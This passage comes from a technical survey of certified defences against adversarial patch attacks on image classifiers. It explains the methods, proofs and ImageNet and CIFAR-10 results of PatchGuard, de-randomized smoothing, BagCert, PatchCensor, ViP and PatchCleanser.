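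On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, Clipped BagNet certified fewer images than interval bound propagation, which certified 30.3%, but it was far more accurate on clean images. Xiang and colleagues attribute the weaker certification result to the dataset's low resolution. A small square cut from a 32×32 picture often contains too little for even a person to recognise, so most local predictions are wrong and the network depends on a few very high scores, which clipping reduces.

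### Counting labels from visible strips

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, by Levine and Feizi, reaches a similar bound by hiding nearly all of the image, whereas Minority Reports hides only a small region at a time. The base classifier predicts a class from one narrow column of pixels or one small block. The method repeats this for every position and returns the class with the most votes. A patch can affect only a few of these predictions because each one uses so little of the image.

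A patch of width m overlaps at most m + s − 1 columns of width s. Each column can take one vote from the true class and give one to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. The label is therefore safe if it leads every other class by more than 2(m + s − 1) votes. A lead of exactly 2(m + s − 1) is also safe if the tie-breaking rule favours the true class. With blocks instead of columns, the patch affects at most (m + s − 1)² votes.

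The ImageNet experiments used 299-pixel images, columns 25 pixels wide and a 42×42 patch, again about 2% of the pixels. The patch overlaps at most 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of the 299 columns, so the true class needs a lead of more than 132 votes. Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images, with 44.6% clean accuracy.

Earlier smoothing methods classified a random sample of an image's altered versions, so they could only estimate how the votes would split. Derandomized smoothing uses few enough columns to classify them all, which makes its certificate exact. Its base classifier can also abstain on a column that contains nothing useful, which clearly raised certified accuracy on MNIST but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

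The base classifier still has to run once per column. Xiang and colleagues measured 388 milliseconds per image for the method and 12 milliseconds for a plain BagNet-17.

Columns also protect less well against wide patches than against tall, narrow ones, because the number of columns a patch overlaps depends only on its width. With 4-pixel columns on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, a patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel tall can affect 27 of the 32 votes. The test would then require a lead of more than 54 votes, which is impossible. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, found that such patches brought the certified accuracy of column smoothing close to zero, and they argue that an attacker has no reason to prefer squares.

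The test also ignores position. Xiang and colleagues give the example of eleven votes in a row, where C is correct and W is wrong:

C C W C C W C C W C C

The correct class leads by 8 votes to 3, and an attacker can change any three neighbouring votes. The image gets no certificate because the lead of 5 is less than the required 6. But any three neighbours include one vote that is already wrong, so the attacker can change only two correct votes, and the correct class would still win 6 to 5.

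### Removing the most suspicious window

PatchGuard came out within weeks of Clipped BagNet. Its method, robust masking, uses the fact that all the affected positions lie next to each other, and works on the grid of local logits rather than on the image. Two of its authors, Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal, later wrote *PatchCleanser*.

For each class, the defence sets negative local logits to zero. It then slides a window over the grid, finds the position where the logits inside the window have the highest sum, and removes them. The window is large enough to cover every logit that the patch can affect. The defence adds up the remaining logits for each class and returns the class with the highest total.

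To prove this, let t be a rival class's total score outside the window that the attacker controls, and e its total inside. The defence removes the window with the highest sum, e′, which is at least e because the attacker's window was one of the candidates. The remaining total is t + e − e′, which is at most t however large the attacker makes the rival's scores inside the window.

The attacker can also lower the true class's scores. At worst, they set these scores to zero throughout their window, and the defence then removes another window that contains real evidence. The defence certifies the image if the true class's remaining total is still higher than t for every rival, wherever the attacker's window lies.

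Here is a small example in one dimension, with six positions and a window of two.

```
                  true class        rival

clean             5  5  5  5  5  5  1  1  1  1  1  1
attacked          0  0  5  5  5  5  90 90 1  1  1  1
window removed    0  0  -  -  5  5  -  -  1  1  1  1
total             10                4
```

The defence turns a 184 to 20 win for the rival into a 10 to 4 win for the true class. Replacing the 90s with smaller scores would not help the attacker, because the rival's total still could not exceed 4.

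Removing a window from every clean image changes few predictions. On ImageNette, BagNet-17 has 95.9% accuracy with all its scores and an average of 95.8% after removing a 6×6 window from its 26×26 grid. The defence adds about 4 milliseconds to the network's 12.

PatchGuard's results also show how to choose the receptive field. A larger one makes the classifier more accurate but exposes more of its scores to the patch. The counts below are for a 32-pixel patch, and the accuracies are for ImageNette with a patch on 2% of the pixels.

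| Network | Positions a patch can reach | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 64 of 576 (11.1%) | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 36 of 676 (5.3%) | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| BagNet-9 | 25 of 729 (3.4%) | 91.8% | 82.8% |

On the full ImageNet, robust masking with BagNet-17 certified 26.0% of images against a 2% patch, compared with 7.1% for Clipped BagNet. Its clean accuracy was 54.6%. Xiang and colleagues trained their network with the strongest window of evidence for the true class removed, so that it learned to use more of the image. With ordinary training, robust masking certified only 13.3%, so about a third of the improvement over Clipped BagNet came from the new way of combining scores and the rest from the training.

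Unlike clipping, robust masking depends on the patch size even when no certificate is being computed, because its window must be large enough for the patch. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) note in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that each PatchGuard model certifies no images against patches larger than its window allows for. Overestimating the patch size does little harm. On ImageNette, a window meant for patches covering 4.5% of the pixels gave 86.0% certified accuracy against patches covering 1%, compared with 89.0% for a window of the right size.

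### Training for the certificate

Clipping and masking are both added to an existing architecture, and the defender must tune their settings. Metzen and Yatsura criticised this and built BagCert, a network trained directly to pass the certification test.

BagCert has a small receptive field like BagNet's, but it converts every local score to 0 or 1, so a position can support one class, several or none. The network then adds up the support for each class and returns the class with the most. The step function that produces the 0s and 1s is flat except at the jump, so its slope can't show which way to adjust the weights. During training, BagCert therefore uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The training objective rewards a larger lead for the true class, up to a fixed margin, because the certificate depends on that lead.

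With scores of 0 and 1, the lead at each position lies between −1 and 1, and both tests need only half the lead that Clipped BagNet does. The first test requires a lead of more than k from the untouched positions, and the second requires a total lead of more than 2k. The second test is essentially Levine and Feizi's. On ImageNet, BagCert has a 56×56 grid, a stride of 4 and a receptive field of 17 pixels, so a 32-pixel patch can reach at most 12 × 12 = 144 of 3,136 positions.

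Metzen and Yatsura applied both tests to the same network. The test that checks each position certified 22.9% of ImageNet images, compared with 18.9% for the test that ignores position. On CIFAR-10 the difference was about three percentage points. The extra checks took no noticeable time, because a table of running totals gives the sum over any rectangle in a few steps. BagCert certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 43 seconds on one graphics processor, with 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5×5 patches.

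### Whether PatchGuard covers the other methods

Xiang and colleagues present PatchGuard as a general framework, with Clipped BagNet and de-randomized smoothing as special cases and BagCert as a later instance. This is a fair description of the designs. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) summarises the shared design as a small receptive field followed by a secure way of combining the features, which can be clipping, masking or majority voting.

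The claim is weaker for PatchGuard's proof. Robust masking removes a window only if it holds more than a fraction T of the evidence for a class, where T is between 0 and 1. The default is 0, so it nearly always removes a window. Xiang and colleagues turn PatchGuard into Clipped BagNet or de-randomized smoothing by setting T to 1, so that it never removes one, but their theorem requires T to be less than 1. The theorem's bound on a rival class's total evidence is t/(1 − T), which grows without limit as T approaches 1. In their ImageNette experiments, certified accuracy against a 2% patch fell from 86.7% at T = 0 to 0% at T = 1.

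Clipped BagNet and de-randomized smoothing can certify images without removing anything because they limit how much each position can contribute. Both of these older methods fit PatchGuard's procedure, but their certificates do not follow from PatchGuard's proof because its theorem does not use such a limit.

Metzen and Yatsura's most general condition comes closer to a common proof. It covers any rule for combining scores under which raising a class's score at one position never lowers that class's total. The test sets every score the patch can reach to 0 for the true class and 1 for the rivals, then checks whether the true class still wins. They prove this for scores of exactly 0 or 1, but the argument also holds for scores in between. If Clipped BagNet's scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the condition becomes the 2k test derived above. Robust masking with T = 0 also meets the requirement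 on how scores are combined, and Metzen and Yatsura suggest using it with their training method.

### Results on ImageNet

The table compares the four methods against a patch covering about 2% of the pixels. The times are for 1,024 images, as reported by Salman and colleagues. They had no code for BagCert and took its time from the published figures, so the comparison is approximate.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
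|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 76.1% | none | 0.67 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 3.05 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.6% | 13.9% | 149.5 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.9% | 8.60 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 3.05 |

Metzen and Yatsura reported that BagCert certified more ImageNet images than any earlier method, including PatchGuard. The 26.0% figure comes from a revised version of the PatchGuard paper that discusses BagCert.

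All four methods had clean accuracy more than 20 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50, and Xiang and colleagues named the small receptive field as a cause. They also noted that Minority Reports did better on CIFAR-10 where alarms were acceptable. It certified 62.1% of images at 90.6% clean accuracy, compared with 57.7% at 84.6% for the best version of PatchGuard. They left detection to future work, and PatchGuard++ soon combined small receptive fields with masked agreement.

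Salman and colleagues showed in 2022 that part of the loss came from the base classifier, not the bound. They kept de-randomized smoothing's voting rule but replaced ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which divides the image into square tokens and can relate any token to any other from the first layer. Certified accuracy rose from 18.3% with ResNet-50 to 31.6% with a transformer of similar size. Their ResNet-50 did better than Levine and Feizi's because they chose more carefully when to stop training. A larger transformer reached 38.3% certified and 69.3% clean accuracy. Transformers can also skip completely blank tokens, which cut the time for 1,024 images from 149.5 seconds with ResNet-50 to 14 seconds with the transformer of similar size.

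## PatchGuard++, PatchCensor and ViP, and agreement from one covering mask

Minority Reports needs nine masks covering each possible patch only because it takes votes over blocks of predictions, which limits false alarms. A defence that raises an alarm at any disagreement needs only one prediction that the patch can't affect, so one mask covering each possible patch is enough. The defender can then use smaller or fewer masks, but has to limit false alarms another way.

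### The theorem and its two versions

Given a classifier f and a covering mask set, the defence computes an ordinary prediction from each whole image and one prediction from each of its masked views. If every masked prediction matches the ordinary one, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

A clean image x satisfies one-mask agreement on its true label y if

f(x_M) = y for every mask M in the covering set.

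In that case, the defence returns y or raises an alarm for any allowed patch the attacker adds. This is because some mask M covers the patch, so f(x′_M) = f(x_M) = y. If the ordinary prediction f(x′) is not y, it disagrees with this masked prediction and causes an alarm.

The second version replaces the true label with the model's own prediction. By the same argument, if f(x_M) = f(x) for every mask, every patch that changes the model's label causes an alarm. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) proves this version, and *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines certified detection the same way. Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ certify against the true label.

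The two conditions can differ only when the model mislabels the clean image, as these three cases for a photograph of a stop sign show.

| Ordinary prediction | Masked predictions | Certified against the true label | Certified against the model's own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | all stop | yes | yes |
| speed limit | all speed limit | no | yes |
| speed limit | all stop | yes | no |

When every prediction for a stop sign is "speed limit", the own-prediction certificate is valid but of little use, because it protects a wrong label. When only the ordinary prediction is wrong, the clean image already causes an alarm. An attacker can remove that alarm only by changing the ordinary prediction to "stop", the correct label.

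Certified accuracy counts only images that the model classifies correctly, so it is the same under both versions. A defender can check the own-prediction condition without knowing the true label, but this does not settle what the condition proves about an input seen in deployment.

### Masking the features instead of the image

PatchGuard++ appeared in April 2021. Xiang and colleagues describe it as a hybrid of PatchGuard, which limits how many features a patch can reach, and Minority Reports, which compares masked predictions. It runs BagNet-33 once to get a grid of features, then slides a mask over the grid rather than over the image.

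The mask has to cover every feature that the patch can influence. For a 32-pixel patch, the mask is the same 8×8 window as in Clipped BagNet's certificate, with 289 possible positions on the grid. Each masked prediction requires only averaging the remaining features and applying the last layer, because most of the computation is already done.

The defence raises an alarm if any masked prediction has a different label from the ordinary prediction and a confidence above a threshold τ. It treats masked predictions with lower confidence as abstentions. If there is no alarm, it returns the ordinary prediction.

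A labelled clean image gets a certificate if every masked prediction has the true label y and a confidence above τ. To prove that this is enough, let F(x) be the grid of features and let w be 1 inside the window that covers all the features the patch can reach, and 0 elsewhere. The features outside the window depend only on pixels outside the patch, so

(1 − w) ⊙ F(x′) = (1 − w) ⊙ F(x).

The masked prediction for this window is therefore the same as on the clean image, with label y and a confidence above τ. If the ordinary prediction on the attacked image is another label, this masked prediction causes an alarm. If the ordinary prediction is y, the defence either returns y or raises an alarm because of another window.

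Two images of a stop sign show what the threshold does. On the first, 288 masked predictions are "stop" with high confidence and one is "speed limit" with a confidence of 0.4. At τ = 0.5 the defence treats the "speed limit" prediction as an abstention and returns "stop", but at τ = 0.3 that prediction causes a false alarm. The image has no certificate at either setting. On the second image, all 289 masked predictions are "stop", but one has a confidence of only 0.4. The defence returns "stop" at both settings, but the image has a certificate only at τ = 0.3.

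Lowering τ therefore raises certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. The ordinary prediction does not depend on τ, so false alarms cause all of the loss in clean accuracy. Xiang and colleagues reported these results for patches covering 2% of the pixels on ImageNette and ImageNet, and 2.4% on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Threshold τ | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
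|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.9% / 87.7% | 62.9% / 28.0% | 84.8% / 68.9% |
| 0.7 | 96.6% / 90.2% | 62.7% / 32.0% | 82.5% / 71.7% |
| 0.6 | 96.1% / 91.8% | 62.1% / 35.5% | 80.2% / 74.3% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% / 92.9% | 60.9% / 39.0% | 78.0% / 76.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 92.2% instead of 92.9% for the last ImageNette figure.)

At τ = 0.3, ImageNet clean accuracy fell to 56.1% and certified accuracy rose to 45.4%. If τ were 0, no prediction would abstain, and a correctly classified image would avoid a false alarm exactly when it had a certificate, so clean and certified accuracy would be equal. The gap between them on ImageNet shrank accordingly, from 34.9 points at τ = 0.8 to 10.7 at τ = 0.3.

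The result at τ = 0.3 also shows how much easier detection is than recovery with this kind of network. The share of ImageNet images certified for detection is 19.4 points higher than the share PatchGuard certifies for recovery, and clean accuracy is slightly higher.

On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard++ was not clearly better than Minority Reports. At τ = 0.5, it was about a point behind Minority Reports' lowest setting on both measures. Minority Reports' higher settings had better clean accuracy than any setting in the PatchGuard++ table, but certified fewer images. The main advantage of PatchGuard++ was speed, and Xiang and colleagues put the computation for Minority Reports at 100 times that of PatchGuard++. This difference matters more on large images. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Minority Reports took about 49 seconds per ImageNet picture on a V100 graphics processor.

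ScaleCert keeps only the strongest activations in an early layer of the network and tries only the masks that overlap the pixels producing them, which leaves fewer than 100 masks per image. Zhou and colleagues say its guarantee is not deterministic, probably because the attacked image influences which masks the defence tries. Han and colleagues, who proposed ScaleCert, acknowledge that rare images may violate their assumption.

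### How a transformer leaves out part of an image

PatchGuard++ cannot be more accurate than BagNet, which is about 63% accurate on ImageNet. PatchCensor went back to masking the image and used a vision transformer, because transformers can leave out part of an image without putting a grey square in its place.

The transformer in PatchCensor divides a 224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of tokens, each 16×16 pixels. An extra token, the class token, collects the information for the final label. In each layer, token i collects information from the others through a weighted sum,

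z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik),

where v_j is what token j contributes and s_ij measures how relevant it is to token i. PatchCensor removes the masked tokens from both sums. The weights of the visible tokens still add up to 1, and nothing from the masked tokens enters the result. This has to happen in every layer, because a masked token that came back later would bring the attacker's pixels with it.

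When a vision transformer ignores the masked tokens, its label depends only on the visible ones, so the clean and attacked images give the same prediction if the mask covers every token the patch touches. A convolutional network can't ignore a region as simply, because it processes whatever colour fills the mask, and the mask's edges can look like part of the scene. Salman and colleagues attributed their gains in certified recovery to the way transformers handle largely masked images.

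A patch touches the most tokens when its first pixel falls in the last column of a token. The other p − 1 pixels then spread over the tokens that follow, so a patch of width p touches at most

⌈(p − 1)/16⌉ + 1

tokens along each axis. For a 32-pixel patch this gives 3, so the mask hides 3×3 tokens, or 48×48 pixels. Moving the mask one token at a time gives (14 − 3 + 1)² = 144 positions, and each hides 4.6% of the image. PatchCensor uses ⌈p/16⌉ + 1 instead, which is one token too many when p is 17, 33 or 49 but otherwise gives the same answer.

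The same 144 masks cover every patch from 18 to 33 pixels wide, so certified accuracy changes in steps as the patch grows. A defender who expects 24-pixel patches can prepare for 33-pixel ones without losing certified accuracy. Smaller tokens would let the masks match the patch size more closely but would require more masks and more computation.

### PatchCensor's results

Huang and colleagues applied the own-prediction test to a standard pretrained transformer with 81.8% accuracy on ImageNet, without further training. Against patches covering 2% of the pixels, it certified 67.2% of images. After they fine-tuned the network on images with random tokens missing, its clean accuracy was 82.7% and its certified accuracy was 69.4%. The summary table in their paper pairs the original network's clean accuracy (81.8%) with the fine-tuned network's certified accuracy (69.4%).

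They also adapted Minority Reports to ImageNet, using their own mask set and a pretrained ResNet-50. That set guarantees only that at least one mask covers each patch, so blocks of nine predictions can no longer provide a certificate, and the adapted defence presumably amounts to one-mask agreement using a convolutional network. It reached 80.6% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy without fine-tuning, and 75.5% and 56.3% with it.

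Before fine-tuning, the two networks differed by about one point in clean accuracy but by eleven in certified accuracy. The transformer's advantage therefore came mostly from changing its prediction less often when part of the image was missing. The size of the advantage is less certain, because fine-tuning lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by five points and barely improved its certified accuracy, which suggests that the training suited it poorly. The older method can also do better than 56.3%, since it later reached 74.3% with PatchCleanser's masks.

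The CIFAR-10 comparison in the summary table has the opposite problem, because it compares PatchCensor without fine-tuning (84.1% certified accuracy) to Minority Reports with fine-tuning (83.3%). After fine-tuning, PatchCensor reaches 88.3% in the detailed tables. But when patches covered at least 18% of the image, the fine-tuned convolutional network did better. At 25%, it certified 65.6% of images and PatchCensor certified 55.9%.

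Fine-tuning helped most on a German dataset of road signs, where the sign fills most of the picture and any mask is likely to hide part of it. For a 2% patch, fine-tuning raised PatchCensor's certified accuracy from 40.9% to 70.3%, though another table in the paper gives 83.7% for the same dataset and patch size. These results matter for the stop-sign example that motivates much of this research, because ImageNet photographs usually have more background that a mask can cover without hiding the object.

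Huang and colleagues also tested smaller objects by shrinking each CIFAR-10 picture and placing it in an otherwise empty 32×32 frame. Shrinking the picture to 20×20 reduced PatchCensor's certified accuracy from 88.9% to 66.6%, PatchGuard's from 53.2% to 10.8%, and de-randomized smoothing's from 51.9% to 1.0%. PatchCensor certifies only detection, while the other two certify recovery, so its higher accuracy partly reflects an easier task. But the steeper fall for the other two makes sense, because most of their local predictions come from regions containing little or none of the object.

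### How often clean images cause alarms

The clean accuracies of PatchCensor and PatchGuard++ are not comparable. PatchGuard++ counts a false alarm as an error, while PatchCensor reports the accuracy of the ordinary prediction and ignores alarms, as it states in a footnote. The difference between the two measures is large.

The fine-tuned PatchCensor raised no alarm on 75.9% of clean ImageNet images and labelled 91.4% of those correctly. Of all clean images, it therefore labelled 69.4% correctly and 6.5% wrongly without an alarm. On the 6.5%, the model makes the same mistake on every masked view, so these images meet the own-prediction condition but not the true-label one.

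If false alarms counted as errors, PatchCensor's clean accuracy would be 69.4%, the same as its certified accuracy. The two accuracies would also be equal for PatchGuard++ with τ = 0, because both methods return the correct label for a clean image exactly when they can certify it. PatchCensor has no threshold to let the defender trade some certified accuracy for fewer alarms.

An image without a certificate may be vulnerable to a real attack. Huang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a mud turtle. The model labelled the clean photograph correctly, but 53 of its 122 predictions were for terrapin, a similar species. With a patch added, all 122 predictions were for terrapin, and the defence raised no alarm.

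### Better-trained transformers in ViP

*ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) ran nearly the same test with better-trained networks. It drops the masked tokens instead of only ignoring them, which avoids computing anything for them and leaves the computation for the visible tokens unchanged.

Unlike PatchCensor, ViP compares the masked predictions only with each other, not with the prediction on the unmasked image. It returns their common label if they agree and raises an alarm otherwise. The proof is still one line, because the mask that covers the patch yields the same label as before the attack, so any common label must equal it. Zhou and colleagues group ViP with PatchCensor under the own-prediction version, but ViP's printed theorem never uses the prediction on the unmasked image. If every masked view of a stop sign is classified as "stop", ViP returns the correct label even if the model misclassifies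 the unmasked image.

Li and colleagues compared three transformers of the same general design on ImageNet, without fine-tuning any for the defence. The first was the one PatchCensor used. The second, DeiT, was trained with stronger data augmentation, that is, on more heavily altered copies of each image. The third began as a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images after most of their tokens have been removed.

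| Network | Clean accuracy, ignoring alarms | Certified, patch up to 33 pixels wide | Certified, patch up to 113 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCensor's transformer | 81.8% | 67.2% | 37.1% |
| DeiT | 81.9% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.7% | 74.6% | 53.4% |

DeiT was only 0.1 points more accurate than PatchCensor's transformer on clean images, but its certified accuracy was 4.2 points higher against the smaller patches and 11.3 points higher against the larger ones. Evidently, networks with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well their predictions withstand masking. The masked autoencoder did best, as one might expect, since it was first trained on incomplete pictures. A larger network does not necessarily help. When Huang and colleagues tried three sizes of transformer on 1,000 ImageNet images, the smallest had both the highest certified accuracy and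 the shortest running time.

The next table lists the ImageNet results from 2021 and 2022 for patches covering 2% of the pixels. HiCert has since improved on these results, but in 2025 Zhou and colleagues still treated ViP as the best earlier method.

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Does a false alarm count as an error on clean images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | BagNet-33 | 60.9% | 39.0% | yes |
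| ScaleCert | ResNet-50 | 58.5% | 55.4% | yes |
| Minority Reports, adapted and fine-tuned | ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 56.3% | no |
| PatchCensor | transformer | 81.8% | 67.2% | no |
| PatchCensor, fine-tuned | transformer | 82.7% | 69.4% | no |
| ViP | masked autoencoder | 83.7% | 74.6% | no |

Even if false alarms counted as errors for every method, ViP would still come out ahead, with 74.6% on both measures.

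### Bands and pairs of patches

With square masks, ViP takes 0.92 seconds per image for patches up to 17 pixels wide. Li and colleagues also tried masks that hide a full-height band of the image. A band moves only from left to right, so covering these patches takes 13 positions instead of 169, and the time falls to 0.11 seconds.

For a 32-pixel patch, the band is three tokens wide and hides 21% of the image, compared with 4.6% for a square mask. Certified accuracy falls only from 74.6% to 70.6%, which is still above PatchCensor's result with square masks. The band certificate also covers more attacks, because a full-height mask hides any patch up to 33 pixels wide, regardless of height.

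ViP was also the first method to certify detection against two patches at once. The attacker may place them far apart, so an ordinary square mask covering both might have to hide nearly the whole image. Li and colleagues instead treat the image as if its left and right edges were joined, and its top and bottom edges too, so a mask that runs off one side continues from the opposite side.

Along one axis, the 14 tokens now form a ring, so any two are at most 7 apart in the shorter direction. If each patch touches at most three tokens along an axis, a mask that starts with the first patch and runs for 7 + 3 = 10 tokens reaches the end of the second. The same holds for the other axis, so some 10×10 mask always covers both patches. The mask has 14 × 14 = 196 possible starting positions.

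Such a mask hides 51% of the tokens. The masked autoencoder still certified 33.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 12.5% for PatchCensor's transformer. When each patch touched at most 2×2 tokens, the figures were 42.0% and 22.2%.

Li and colleagues also used the masked autoencoder for certified recovery. For this they took a vote among predictions from narrow visible strips, as de-randomized smoothing does, instead of checking for agreement under small masks. This method certified 40.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, with 70.4% clean accuracy.

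## PatchCleanser in 2021 and recovery with a second mask

When masked predictions disagree, *PatchCleanser* adds a second mask to the views that disagree and uses the results to choose which label to return. PatchCensor and ViP raise an alarm in this case, but *PatchCleanser* never does. It certifies recovery and works with any image classifier.

### Why one round of masks cannot recover the label

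The smallest mask set that Xiang and colleagues tested for PatchCleanser has four masks. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the covering formula makes each mask 128 pixels wide. Masks 1 to 4 cover the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right corners of the image, in that order, and overlap in the middle. Only mask 2 hides a patch in the top right corner, and only mask 4 hides one in the bottom right.

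Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a dog "dog" under any one or two of these masks. An attacker puts a patch in the top right corner. The view with mask 2 still gets the label "dog", but in the worst case the attacker turns the other three labels into "cat". In the order of the masks, the defender sees

cat, dog, cat, cat.

Now suppose the classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat under any one or two masks, and the attacker puts a patch in the bottom right corner. The classifier still labels the view with mask 4 "cat". The attacker changes the label under mask 2 to "dog" and leaves the labels under masks 1 and 3 as "cat". The defender again sees cat, dog, cat, cat.

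A rule that uses only this list must return the same label for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong. A majority vote mislabels the dog, and trusting the one prediction that disagrees mislabels the cat. Confidence scores don't help, because an attacker who controls a prediction also controls its confidence. Better training also doesn't help, because the classifier already makes no mistakes on either clean photograph.

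The same construction works for any two patch positions A and B if no single mask covers both. On the dog photograph, the patch is at A. The masks that cover A give "dog", and the attacker makes all the others give "cat". On the cat photograph, the patch is at B. The masks that cover B give "cat". None of them covers A, so the attacker can make every mask that covers A give "dog" and all the others give "cat", which produces the same list of predictions as the dog photograph.

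*CertMask* tries to avoid a second round of masking by covering every possible patch with k masks and returning the class that appears exactly k times among the predictions. This can fail for any k. On the cat photograph, the attacker can make "dog" appear exactly k times.

The certificates assume this same worst case. A one-round rule might often return the right label against real patches, but that cannot be proved from the list of labels alone.

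### Adding the second mask

Masks 2 and 4 together hide both corners. With both applied, the classifier labels the dog photograph "dog" and the cat photograph "cat", and the attacker can't change either label. The tables below show the labels for every combination of two masks, with capitals marking the labels the attacker can't change. Applying the same mask twice is the same as applying it once, so the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the one-mask labels.

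```
                dog photograph,           cat photograph,
                patch under mask 2        patch under mask 4

second mask     1    2    3    4          1    2    3    4

first mask 1    cat  DOG  cat  cat        cat  dog  cat  CAT
first mask 2    DOG  DOG  DOG  DOG        dog  dog  dog  CAT
first mask 3    cat  DOG  cat  cat        cat  dog  cat  CAT
first mask 4    cat  DOG  cat  cat        CAT  CAT  CAT  CAT
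```

The labels in the two tables differ only where masks 2 and 4 meet. PatchCleanser's algorithm, double masking, finds this difference without computing the whole table:

1. Classify the image under each mask in the covering set. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each view that has a different label and add every mask in the set to it, one at a time. If all the resulting labels match the view's own label, return that label.
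3. If no view passes this test, return the most common label.

On the dog photograph, the most common label is "cat", and only the view with mask 2 gets a different label. Every label in row 2 is "dog", so the defence returns "dog". On the cat photograph, the view with mask 2 also gets a different label, but row 2 contains a "cat", so the view fails the test and the defence returns the most common label, "cat".

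The test works because a mask that hides the patch leaves an effectively clean image, and a second mask should not change its label. If the first mask misses the patch, some second mask will hide it, and the label should then change back to the correct one.

### Proof that two masks are enough

Write x_{M,N} for the image x with masks M and N both applied. The clean image satisfies two-mask agreement on its true label y if

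f(x_{M,N}) = y for all masks M and N in the covering set,

including the case M = N. Xiang and colleagues call this two-mask correctness. If it holds, double masking returns y for every allowed patch.

To prove this, let x′ be the attacked image and let H be a mask that covers the patch. Any view of x′ that includes H is identical to the same view of the clean image, so its label is y. The algorithm can return a label in three ways.

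**All the first-round labels agree.** One of them is the label under H, which is y, so the defence returns y.

If a minority view with mask N passes the test with label c, then adding any second mask, including H, leaves the label at c. The view with both N and H has label y, so c = y.

If no minority view passes, the defence returns the most common label, which must be y. If it were not y, the view with H, which has the label y, would be in the minority, and the defence would have tested it. Every view that combines H with a second mask also has the label y, so the view with H would have passed and the defence would already have returned y.

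The proof does not depend on how the defence breaks ties for the most common label or on the order in which it tests the minority views. The same three steps also prove the correctness of a variant that *MRCert* (2026) describes. This variant compares the masked labels with the label of the unmasked image, and returns the unmasked image's label if no view passes the test.

In the four-mask example, the condition would fail if masks 2 and 4 together hid so much of the dog that the classifier labelled even the clean view "cat". The two tables would then match in every entry, and the defence would return "cat" for both photographs.

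For the mask sets used here, two-mask agreement is the weakest condition that could work against an attacker with full control. Each mask hides some patch position that no other mask hides. If the label is wrong under masks M and N together, the attacker puts the patch where only M hides it. If the view with M alone is correct, adding N changes its label, so it fails the test, and the attacker can give all the other first-round views the same wrong label. If the view with M alone is wrong, the attacker gives every other view that same wrong label.

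Certifying an input that may already contain a patch is a separate problem, which MRCert addresses.

### The cost of the second round

When the classifier gives every masked view of a clean image the same label, PatchCleanser needs one classifier call per mask, or 36 in its standard setting. Each minority view adds another round of calls. The order of the two masks doesn't matter, so k masks give k(k + 1)/2 different views, as Saxena and colleagues point out. For 36 masks, that is 36 single-mask views and 630 pairs, or 666 in all. Certification requires the correct label on all 666, although the check can stop at the first error.

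Xiang and colleagues timed the defence on ImageNet with a vision transformer on one graphics processor. The undefended transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per image, and PatchCleanser with 36 masks averaged 672.4 milliseconds, about 40 times as long. An attacker can slow the defence further by making many views disagree. In the worst case it has to classify nearly all 666 views, which would take about 11 seconds at the speed of the undefended network. Several graphics processors can share the work because the views are independent.

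The simplest way to save time is to use fewer, larger masks. With four masks, PatchCleanser took 78.8 milliseconds per image. Clean accuracy was 82.7%, only about a point lower than with 36 masks, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Two of the four masks together hide at least 57% of the image, compared with at most 16% for two of the 36.

Xiang and colleagues also give a faster version of the second round, which they call challenger masking. It picks one masked view as the candidate and a view with a different label as the challenger, then classifies the image with both masks applied. If the resulting label matches the challenger's, the method discards the candidate and the challenger takes its place. Otherwise, it discards the challenger. It repeats this until only one label is left.

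Each comparison removes one mask, so there are at most 35 comparisons and the defence makes at most 36 + 35 = 71 calls. The certificate is the same as for double masking. Under two-mask agreement, the mask that hides the patch wins every comparison, because adding any other mask still gives y. Clean accuracy is slightly lower because a wrong minority label only has to win the comparisons in which it takes part, whereas double masking returns such a label only if it stays the same under every second mask.

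Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, report that many certified defences, including PatchCleanser, need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. They reduce this by splitting the network in two. The first part has a small receptive field and runs once per image. Double masking then hides features instead of pixels, so only the second part runs again for each mask. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended transformer. They certify over 18 percentage points more of the ImageNet images than earlier defences of similar speed, but still fewer than PatchCleanser.

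### Results on ImageNet and other datasets

In its main result, PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. PatchGuard, the best earlier recovery defence in the comparison, reached 54.6% and 26.0%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is therefore higher than the clean accuracy of any earlier recovery defence in the comparison.

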